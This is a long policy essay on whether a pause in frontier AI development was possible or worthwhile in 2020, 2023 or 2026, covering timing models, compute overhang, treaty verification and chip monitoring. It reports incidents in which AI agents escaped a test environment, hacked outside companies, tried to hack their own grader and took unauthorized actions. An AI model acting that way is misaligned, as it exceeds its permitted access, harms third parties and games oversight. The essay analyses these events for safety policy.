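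Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026 because it feared falling behind less careful rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company was relying on a forecast. The forecast may well be right, but the promise is not evidence for it. GovAI reports another reason for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that its models had reached a threshold, because a dangerous result could have triggered a very costly pause.

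The new policy still contains conditional promises to delay. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has a highly capable model, lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. This implies that competitors would need time to replace a leader that delays, and that the leader can use some of that time. Anthropic says it will also delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. This promise closely resembles the best strategy at a 50% risk in Grace's game, where each side should hold back if the other does.

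Rivals did copy part of the 2023 policy. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company puts pressure on the others. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way to spread tests and filters, which require relatively little of a company, but nobody has yet used it to spread a long halt in training.

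OpenAI interrupted some of its training in the summer of 2026. In July, it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for better security. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

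Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training as well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause lasted several weeks and followed incidents in which Anthropic's models had taken unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the pause covered the riskier training environments for unreleased models, and that most of this training had since resumed.

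There is little sign that a rival took OpenAI's place. Its main competitor had slowed part of its own work over much the same period, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra only 16 days after announcing the pause. The model came from the company's largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The pause was too short and too partial to test what would happen to a company that stopped for a year, but it refutes the strictest version of the premise, that a company in a race cannot slow down at all without losing its place. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote afterwards that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns to "become commonplace" until the industry agreed on safety standards.

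The accident had made the danger concrete for the people in charge, and Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Nothing comparable had happened in 2020 or 2023. The summer's pauses are therefore evidence that companies will slow briefly after a serious scare, but only weak evidence that the same companies would have slowed earlier in response to an argument.

Employees of these companies published their petition to Washington, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. The signers write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They want the government to help develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet or offer to stop work themselves.

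Amodei and Pachocki signed, and both their companies endorsed the text. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a rough count in which 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the petition with the training pauses. That is doubtful for OpenAI, because the company had started shutting down some of its research jobs immediately after the breach.

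Critics objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that "it could theoretically stop itself", in the words of The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The complaint is fair to executives, who decide what their companies train, but less fair to an individual engineer, whom the company can replace much more easily than the market can replace the company. The companies would have had more trouble if several hundred senior researchers had refused to work at the same time. Nobody organized such a refusal, so the petition shows that many insiders believed in the prisoner's dilemma but does not test whether they were right.

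### Researchers who moved the date

Other critics accuse safety-minded researchers of speeding up the field, particularly the people at OpenAI, including Amodei, who built GPT-2 and GPT-3 and later founded Anthropic. In 2017 Amodei and colleagues were developing ways to train AI systems on human feedback. They wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with, so they joined the effort to make OpenAI's models larger. In April 2019 a group of OpenAI researchers showed an improved GPT-2 to Bill Gates, who had doubted whether Microsoft should invest. The demonstration persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead, according to Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI.

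Microsoft's money and chips made GPT-3 possible. Some colleagues wanted to increase model size gradually. Amodei argued for going as fast as possible and delaying the release, so that OpenAI would have time to make the model safe before others caught up. In January 2020 he and several future co-founders of Anthropic published their finding that language models improve predictably with scale. This showed competitors why larger models were worth paying for. The critics add that training on human feedback, which began as safety research, made the models easier to use and therefore to sell. They guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

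The researchers argued at the time that somebody else would soon have done the same, and that it was better for careful people to be first. The second argument now looks weak in the case of GPT-3, because OpenAI began offering access to the model about two weeks after publishing the paper on it. Amodei now makes a broader defense. He argues that a leading company can pull the others toward safer practices, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and says that the company has surely made many mistakes in dealing with this tension.

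That concession counts against the view that slowing down is pointless. If a company speeds up the field by being ahead, it could slow the field at least a little by being less far ahead, which means other companies would not fully make up for its slowdown.

How much difference the researchers made depends on how far behind the next group was. Hao concludes that nobody else, even in Silicon Valley, was willing to spend without limit on larger models until ChatGPT appeared. After GPT-3, the head of Google's research division urged his colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders declined. Meta's leaders were not interested either. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for a project without explaining exactly what it would be good for.

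On the other hand, Google had trained a model with 11 billion parameters by October 2019, and Microsoft had one with 17 billion by February 2020, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By April 2022, months before ChatGPT, Google had reached 540 billion. Other companies were clearly moving in the same direction, though more slowly and with less conviction. The timing of the models that followed GPT-3 doesn't show how long they would have taken without it, because their developers had already seen that the method worked. Both estimates of the delay are guesses, but a year or two seems easier to defend than the critics' "at least a few years".

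If a few people's choices brought the date forward, the same people could have delayed it by choosing differently, but only until another group did the same work. One determined team can speed up a field, while slowing it down requires restraint from everyone able and willing to go ahead. In 2019 that was very few people, perhaps a single team, so the argument is strong for that year. Even then it has a practical weakness, because the people who could have held back were the ones most convinced that larger models would work and that they should be the first to build them.

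By the spring of 2023, no single company could have slowed AI development much by dropping out. Google had declared ChatGPT an emergency, Meta was putting its full resources into catching up, and Chinese investors had begun to fund very large models. A long delay would have required all of the leading American companies to hold back together, or a government to make them.

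## The view that an earlier slowdown would have come too soon to help

Someone could accept that governments had the power to pause AI development in 2023 and still think that this was not a real opportunity, because a pause would have achieved nothing. On this view, researchers would have spent the pause studying models too weak to show the dangers that matter, and developers would then have resumed where they stopped.

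Amodei now wants developers to slow down, but he thinks an earlier slowdown would have come too soon to help. He wrote in September 2026 that a pause "made little sense back then" because he saw no good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, or engage in significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Slowing down to work on their alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine" and thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

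Amodei says he changed his mind for two reasons. The first is that AI progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. The second is the escape that July of OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. He fears that a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

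In 2023 Amodei ran one of the companies that a pause would have stopped, so he had a commercial reason to think it pointless. He is right that no model of that year could have done what OpenAI's agents did, but the comparison with bacteria goes too far. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, told a user that its rules mattered more than not harming him and called him a potential threat. The chatbot had no means of hurting anyone, but its makers had failed to get the behavior they wanted, and researchers could have studied why. Their findings would have justified a delay only if they also helped with the stronger models that came later.

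### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses mathematical models to ask when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if their only aim is to give everyone now alive the longest and best life. This standpoint, which philosophers call person-affecting, gives no weight to future generations, so extinction is bad only because of the people it kills.

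About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence under human control could cure aging and most diseases. He therefore compares launching one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because everyone's death rate would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives a life expectancy of about 40 years.

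Waiting may be better than either, since safety research can lower the risk. Let *p*₀ be the probability that an immediate launch kills everyone, and *r* the rate at which research reduces that probability. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the launch comes after *t* years, a person can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

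more years. The first term covers the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best waiting time is the one that makes *E* as large as possible:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the result is zero or less, people should launch at once. When safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and Bostrom gets these waiting times:

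| Risk of an immediate launch | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best wait | none | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |

In the column for a 50% starting risk, the expression in square brackets is 2.68, its logarithm is 0.99, and dividing by *r* gives a delay of 9.4 years. Over that time the risk falls to 18.6%, while about 21% of the people now alive die of ordinary causes. Life expectancy still rises, from 700 years with an immediate launch to about 910. Another year's delay would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die before a launch that would have saved them, so life expectancy would not rise further. With a higher starting risk, the delay is longer but ends at the same 18.6% risk.

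If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the wait in the 50% column grows to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, the wait falls to 6.7 years.

In the first model, a late pause has no advantage over an early one, because a year of research removes a tenth of the risk whenever it takes place. Bostrom's preference for a late pause comes from a second model with two phases. Phase 1 lasts until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between then and large-scale deployment. During Phase 1, researchers can study only the system's predecessors and do not know its final design. In Phase 2, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work.

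Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall". In his scenarios, research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of Phase 2 and 25% a year for the following year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10% for five years, and to 2% after that, as researchers run out of easier problems.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 10% of the risk each year until then, so an initial risk of 50% falls to 29.5% by the time the system exists. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to 15.4%. At the rate of progress before AGI, the same reduction would have taken more than six years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people can also shorten this early stage, the best plan is to hurry through it and then pause, launching 11 months before AGI would otherwise have existed.

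Bostrom wrote about decisions from 2026 onward, but his reasoning counts even more heavily against a pause in 2023, when researchers were further from the system they needed to study. The weak point of his argument is that he assumed how fast early and late safety research lower the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody has measured either rate, and his advice to hurry depends on a large difference between them.

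The view also depends on the final pause being long enough. Bostrom favors a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, but he puts that lead at a few months. If the late pause in the scenario above could last only 3.6 months, the risk would stop falling at 20.6%. Lowering it to 15.4% would then have required about 2.7 more years of research before the pause. Anyone who expects competition to cut the final pause short therefore has a reason to want extra time earlier, and the United States seemed to have more time to spare in 2023.

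### Whose interests count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number who might live in the far future. Häggström adds that many people alive today care about humanity continuing, not only about having long and pleasant lives. He thinks most would find it absurd to accept a substantial risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

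Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he planned a second analysis aimed at minimizing extinction risk, but left it out because the text was already too long. Häggström sees this as a way to avoid responsibility for the conclusion. Philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, so that charge seems too harsh. But anyone who uses the paper to argue against a pause in 2023 has to defend its exclusion of future generations.

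The omission greatly changes the answer. Suppose the aim is only that humanity survives, and that other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, have a one in a thousand chance of destroying it each year, a figure invented for this example. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the same kind of calculation gives a wait of about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is below 1%. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the general rule that delay tends to make humanity safer if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks of extinction, and less safe if it is low, because a superintelligence could help prevent the other disasters.

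In Bostrom's five-year scenario, one more year before AGI would lower the final risk from 15.4% to 13.9%, but 2.5% of living people would die during that year. The delay does slightly more harm than good if only the life expectancy of people alive today counts, but it is a clear gain for someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives. So even if Bostrom is right about how slowly early research goes, a pause in 2023 would still have had a small benefit, and people who weigh present and future lives differently will disagree about whether it would have justified the delay.

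### What researchers could have learned from GPT-4

Nora Belrose argued against an early slowdown during the 2023 debate. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, she wrote that a pause would damage alignment research, lead to sudden jumps in capability when it ended, and push work underground or into countries with looser rules. She thought a worldwide pause was unlikely, and she opposed one in principle because she feared that a world government strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

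She argued that a pause would have hindered research because engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try. They build it, see what goes wrong and fix it. A pause would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she believed developers could already align fairly well. She also worried that researchers would have to ask a government agency for permission to do safety work, in case the work made models more capable.

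Belrose cites as evidence the years before GPT-3, when people who worried about AI had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. MIRI, then the leading group in theoretical safety research, has since said that its efforts failed. Belrose also cites the "assistance games" that the computer scientist Stuart Russell began to develop in 2016, in which a machine has to work out what a person wants. She says most researchers now consider them irrelevant to modern AI.

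This early work did not carry over to later systems, but the years before 2020 are a poor guide to a pause in 2023, because researchers would have had GPT-4 to study, along with many smaller language models built in much the same way. Other early methods did carry over. When Amodei and colleagues developed training on human feedback in 2017, they tried it on simple video games and simulated robots. By 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic were using it to turn raw language models into helpful assistants. Belrose cites this as proof that alignment research was going well, but it also shows that a method developed on very weak systems can work on much stronger ones. Anthropic first published its method of training a model on written principles in 2022, and in September 2026 Amodei still pointed to Claude's constitution as part of the company's work on AI risk.

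Knowing about a problem early was not always enough to solve it. Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, when he and several colleagues published a list of safety problems. The list included reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents tried to break into their own grader. The researchers had identified the right problem in 2016, using examples like a cleaning robot, but the field still had no reliable solution when the problem became dangerous. Finding one may have required stronger models to work on, as Amodei would argue. Or too few people may have worked on it, in which case a pause would have helped only if it had also brought in more researchers.

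Belrose also drew a mistaken lesson from GPT-4. She argued that because training gives developers full access to a model's inner workings, training would detect a secret plan to kill someone and almost surely make such planning less likely. But training discourages only behavior that lowers the model's score, and hacking the grader can raise it. Her optimism about the models of 2023 therefore did not apply to the agents of 2026. This supports Amodei's point that some dangers were invisible at the time and undermines Belrose's claim that there was little left to improve.

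These cases suggest that experiments on real learning systems carried over better than theory written without them. A pause in 2023 would have given researchers more time for such experiments, on models that could already hold a conversation and write code. Some of that work would have been useful later, but the experiments would probably have taught researchers little about groups of agents that cooperate against their makers.

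### The compute overhang

Even if researchers had used the time well, a compute overhang might have undone the benefit when the pause ended. Belrose noted that most proposals would have stopped the training of larger models while chip companies kept improving their hardware. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.

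She thinks a sudden jump at the end of the ban would be worse than steady growth to the same level. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, developers can find its faults, correct them and use it to help check its successor. After a sudden jump, they may have no time to do so. In her view, almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such jumps. Bostrom lists the same danger and adds that methods would improve during a pause. In an extreme case, people could eventually run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and no government could control them.

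How serious this problem is depends mostly on the length of the pause. By Belrose's figure, a fixed budget buys about a third more computing power each year. If better methods also bring the standard threefold yearly gain, the same budget would be about four times as effective after one year. After six months it would be about twice as effective, a small gain compared with the 25-fold difference in training compute between GPT-4 and Grok 4. After five years it would be nearly 1,000 times as effective. Both figures are probably too high, because many improvements in method come from large training runs that a pause would have prevented.

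The overhang argument is therefore weak against the six-month pause that the March 2023 open letter proposed, but much stronger against a ban of many years that does not restrict chip production. A government could reduce the overhang by restricting chip production as well, or by lifting the ban through a limit on training compute that rises a little every few months. Belrose doubted that any government would manage this, because she expected the end of a pause to become a political fight that had little to do with the state of safety research.

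The argument also assumes that companies would have kept buying chips during a pause, which is more plausible for 2026 than for 2023. Spending on compute has grown enormously since 2023, partly because each new model earned more than the last. If developers had been unable to train stronger models after GPT-4, investors would have had less reason to fund data centers. An early pause might then have left fewer unused chips than the trend suggests, and fewer than a pause of the same length would leave today. It is unclear how much slower spending would have grown, since companies could still have earned a lot by selling access to GPT-4.

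### Work that did not need stronger models

The bacteria comparison applies to research on models but not to laws, inspections or computer security, which take years to set up however capable the models are. *Pause For Thought*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's summary of the 2023 debate, separates two proposals that people often confuse. In one, the top laboratories use up their lead on safety research when the time is right. In the other, a pause lasts until social and political preparations are finished. Amodei's objection is a good argument against carrying out the first proposal in 2023, but it hardly applies to the second.

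Amodei's own plan shows how much preparation was still missing three years later. Its first step is to give outside evaluators the same continuing access to a company that employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator could have started this work at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2023, because it did not require a model from 2026. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he says some forms of agreement are legally difficult without government help. In November 2026 he was still offering only an "early outline" of possible legislation.

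Other people found the same gaps. According to thezvi's account of the employees' petition of July 2026, Anthropic supported the petition and said its own research pointed to the need for tools to deliberately pace frontier AI development. The security work that held up OpenAI's training that summer could also have begun years earlier. Bostrom's late pause needs preparation too. He finds that safety tests are valuable when nobody knows how dangerous a system is. In his five-year scenario, they lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%, although the average wait doubles to three years. But the tests help only if the people in charge are willing and able to delay a system that fails, and somebody has to give them that authority in advance.

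This reply is weakened by the fact that none of the work required a pause. Governments and companies had more than three years between GPT-4 and the summer of 2026, and they could have placed evaluators in laboratories or drafted laws while development continued. They mostly did not, because few of the people in charge felt any urgency. If inattention was the problem, another six or twelve months might have passed in the same way. But a pause might have created the missing attention, because it would have shown publicly that the government took the danger seriously and would have required officials to build a way to enforce it.

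People who followed the 2023 letter disagreed about whether an early pause would make later ones easier. thezvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, expected six months without larger training runs to have very little impact on the pace of progress. He valued the proposal almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent, because it could develop good habits and make later cooperation easier. Bostrom fears that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. He also warns that the public may stop believing people who call for a pause if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows.

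Events since 2023 give some evidence on the last of these fears. Developers ignored the letter and no catastrophe followed, but many people at AI companies signed the 2026 petition, and Amodei himself came to favor slowing down. The failed appeal evidently did not discredit the idea for good. It is harder to say whether an actual pause would have, since a pause costs companies far more money than an open letter does.

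### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could test part of Amodei's claim by taking safety methods published in 2023 and 2024, before anyone knew how later agents would misbehave, and applying them to the models of 2026. If many of the methods worked, more time for the same kind of research would probably have been useful. If they worked on GPT-4 but failed on its successors, Amodei would be largely right. Researchers could also develop new methods on open-weight models of roughly GPT-4's ability, which are still available, but this would be less convincing because they would already know which failures to look for.

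The history of research on GPT-4 could also help answer the question. If people were still making important discoveries about it two years after its release, a pause would have let them learn more before the next model arrived. If most of the discoveries came in the first few months, another year would have added little. The best evidence on security and inspections would be the companies' own records. Some projects take 18 months however many people work on them, and a delay in 2023 would have helped with those if someone had started them. It would not have helped with projects that managers had decided not to pay for.

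How much this matters depends on how much time safety work needs in total. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two with current models would make a large difference. If he is right, a well-timed slowdown in 2026 could still provide most of the useful time, and the world lost little by not pausing in 2023. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems speed up the research, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If Lifland is right, no late pause that one country can take without losing its lead will be long enough, and even inefficient years of early research would have been worth having.

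## The view that the window depends on chips and models and is still open

Amodei may be right that 2026 is a better time to slow down than 2023 was, but that helps only if slowing down is still possible. Some researchers think it is, and that this depends little on where the leading developers are. In their view, governments can restrict frontier AI as long as they can find the chips, limit what anyone trains on them and check that rivals do the same. The United States might once have done this alone, and could now do it with China. The window would close only when chips, methods or dangerous models had spread beyond both countries' control.

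Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes the fullest case for this view. He thinks major governments could still restrain AI development if they came to believe that it posed unacceptable risks, but that several trends may soon take that option away.

### A limit that two rivals could check

Barnett bases his analysis on a draft treaty that he and several colleagues at MIRI published the year before in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition of states led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

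The limit is low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and better methods let developers build more capable models with less compute. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of GPT-4's compute.

The limit works only if nobody can hide a large group of chips. The draft therefore bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a third of their peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second each, they would need about six years to reach the banned level. Governments would track new chips from the factory onward and look for hidden ones through supply records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, while engineers worked on tamper-resistant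 devices that can distinguish training from ordinary use.

Because a cap on compute does not stop researchers from finding better methods, the draft agreement also restricts research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Countries that stayed outside it could face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China, without worldwide enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before a developer in another country caught up. If that is right, the two governments together now have about as long a lead over the rest of the world as the United States seemed to have over China in 2023. But a joint pause would require them to reach an agreement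 and check on each other, whereas one government can order a pause on its own.

### Why training is easier to restrict than use

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Governments that want to stop training have to watch a limited number of large sites, but to stop people from running a dangerous model, they would have to watch small clusters all over the world.

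Deleting the model would not solve the problem. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also spread copies over many chips during training and save many intermediate versions. Even a company that destroyed every copy could not prove it to a rival government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

He therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model, by which he means any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help someone build a system that could, or be modified to do either.

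### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder or impossible, in four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cheaters defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments cannot track new production | |
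| Training limits | | Developers can train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Methods keep improving; new approaches need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone builds one; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can survive and spread on its own |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts or war breaks out between states | |

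The developments also make one another worse. If governments lose track of chips, for example, better training methods become more dangerous because more people have unmonitored hardware to use them on. Eight of the other developments can lead directly to someone building a dangerous model. Governments can also add to the problem by stockpiling chips before a ban or refusing to declare the ones in military data centers.

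Three of the four problems that Barnett considers reversible are political, while the five he considers almost impossible to reverse all concern methods or models. Governments can change their minds about inspections, but researchers cannot forget a method, and nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This matters to the dispute between Karnofsky and Habryka over 2023 because the lack of political appetite that Karnofsky saw that year can disappear later, while the methods developers discover in the meantime will remain.

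### No warning before it is too late

A point of no return is a development after which restriction is no longer feasible, even if every major government wants it. Barnett doubts that anyone would recognize one in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows a model's capabilities before its developer has trained it. There is also no reliable way to measure whether a model is good enough at AI research to set off dangerous development on its own.

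Events in the fall of 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether the window is still open. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). A model that nearly doubles the pace of AI research arguably meets Barnett's definition already, since it could substantially help someone build a more dangerous one. If so, one of the developments he rates as almost impossible to reverse has happened, and a limit on training is no longer enough.

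Supporters of his view have a partial answer. Amodei says models cannot yet build their successors without human help. Using them to speed up research on that scale also takes a great deal of computing power, so inspectors could still watch the large data centers where it happens. But this would make the plan somewhat less simple than the original, in which people could use existing models freely because none of them was dangerous.

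Barnett concludes that governments should act early and keep their options open, much as Collingridge advised. Croy objected that such flexibility costs money, but Barnett thinks the first steps are fairly cheap. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. They could also require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and exchange information with China about where large data centers are. None of these steps stops AI development, and a government could have begun most of them in 2020 or 2023 without knowing how dangerous AI would become.

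### The same conditions in 2020 and 2023

Barnett describes only the situation in 2026. Applying his list to earlier years requires some guesswork, but the rough picture is as follows.

| Condition | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments could find most large groups of chips | Yes | Probably | Probably, but smuggling has hidden many |
| A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
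| Governments have a proven way to check how chips are used | No | No | No, only early versions |
| Frontier training needs a large cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes, but training across many sites is improving |
| No model greatly speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Open-weight models are well behind the frontier | Yes | Yes | No |
| The economy depends little on AI progress | Yes | Mostly | No |
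| Governments that would have to agree | Perhaps one | Perhaps one | At least two |
| The United States and China would accept inspections | Untested | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Most of the technical conditions for a slowdown were better in 2020 and 2023. Improved training methods have probably worsened them the most. By the standard estimate, developers in 2026 need about 1/27 of the compute that the same ability took in 2023. Matching GPT-4 would then take about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than the 10^24 that Scher and colleagues would allow. A limit in 2023 could have kept most developers from reaching that level, at least for a while, but in 2026 they could reach it with a permitted training run.

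Chips are a more mixed case. There were far fewer in 2020, and Chinese companies had no need to smuggle them because American export controls had not yet begun. The controls later limited China's supply but also gave buyers a reason to keep purchases out of official records. Even so, chips provide the strongest reasons to believe the window is still open, because most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centers and the supply chain remains very narrow.

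No one could have verified an agreement at any of the three dates. That mattered less in 2020 or 2023, when the United States might have restricted its own developers without verification. By 2026, researchers had at least worked out in some detail what inspection methods would have to do, so an agreement between the two powers may be closer in this one respect than it was when the chips were easier to count.

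### How long an agreement could last

Verification has to reveal cheating early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader can respond only until the follower catches up, a period Gan calls the response window.

During the pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can move faster. If the follower cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

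The model then asks how short the window can become before the agreement fails. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time and 1.0 if it does. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, so the chance that they miss it throughout a window of *w* months is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

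3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Each country loses 27*m* to monitoring and gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so the highest rate both will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 discoveries a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical response window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, each country would lose more to the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it would gain from the agreement.

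The date changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
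| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan presents the model as an illustration. No evidence supports its values for survival and strategic control, and the monitoring cost is also invented. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, which Gan used to fit the model, are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan examines the leader's temptation to cheat less closely, since the main example keeps the follower's response time fixed at 12 months. If that window also shrank as chips accumulated, the agreement could fail after 12.4 months.

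Two other assumptions may matter more. The model treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in Gan's simulation the leader could restart after 36 months and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It also assumes milder risks of disaster than the scenario Gan used for the rest of the model. With that scenario's own risks, a race at the start of the pause would be so dangerous that the leader's threat to restart would not be believable, and the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The figure of 6.89 months is therefore not an estimate of how quickly real inspectors would have to work.

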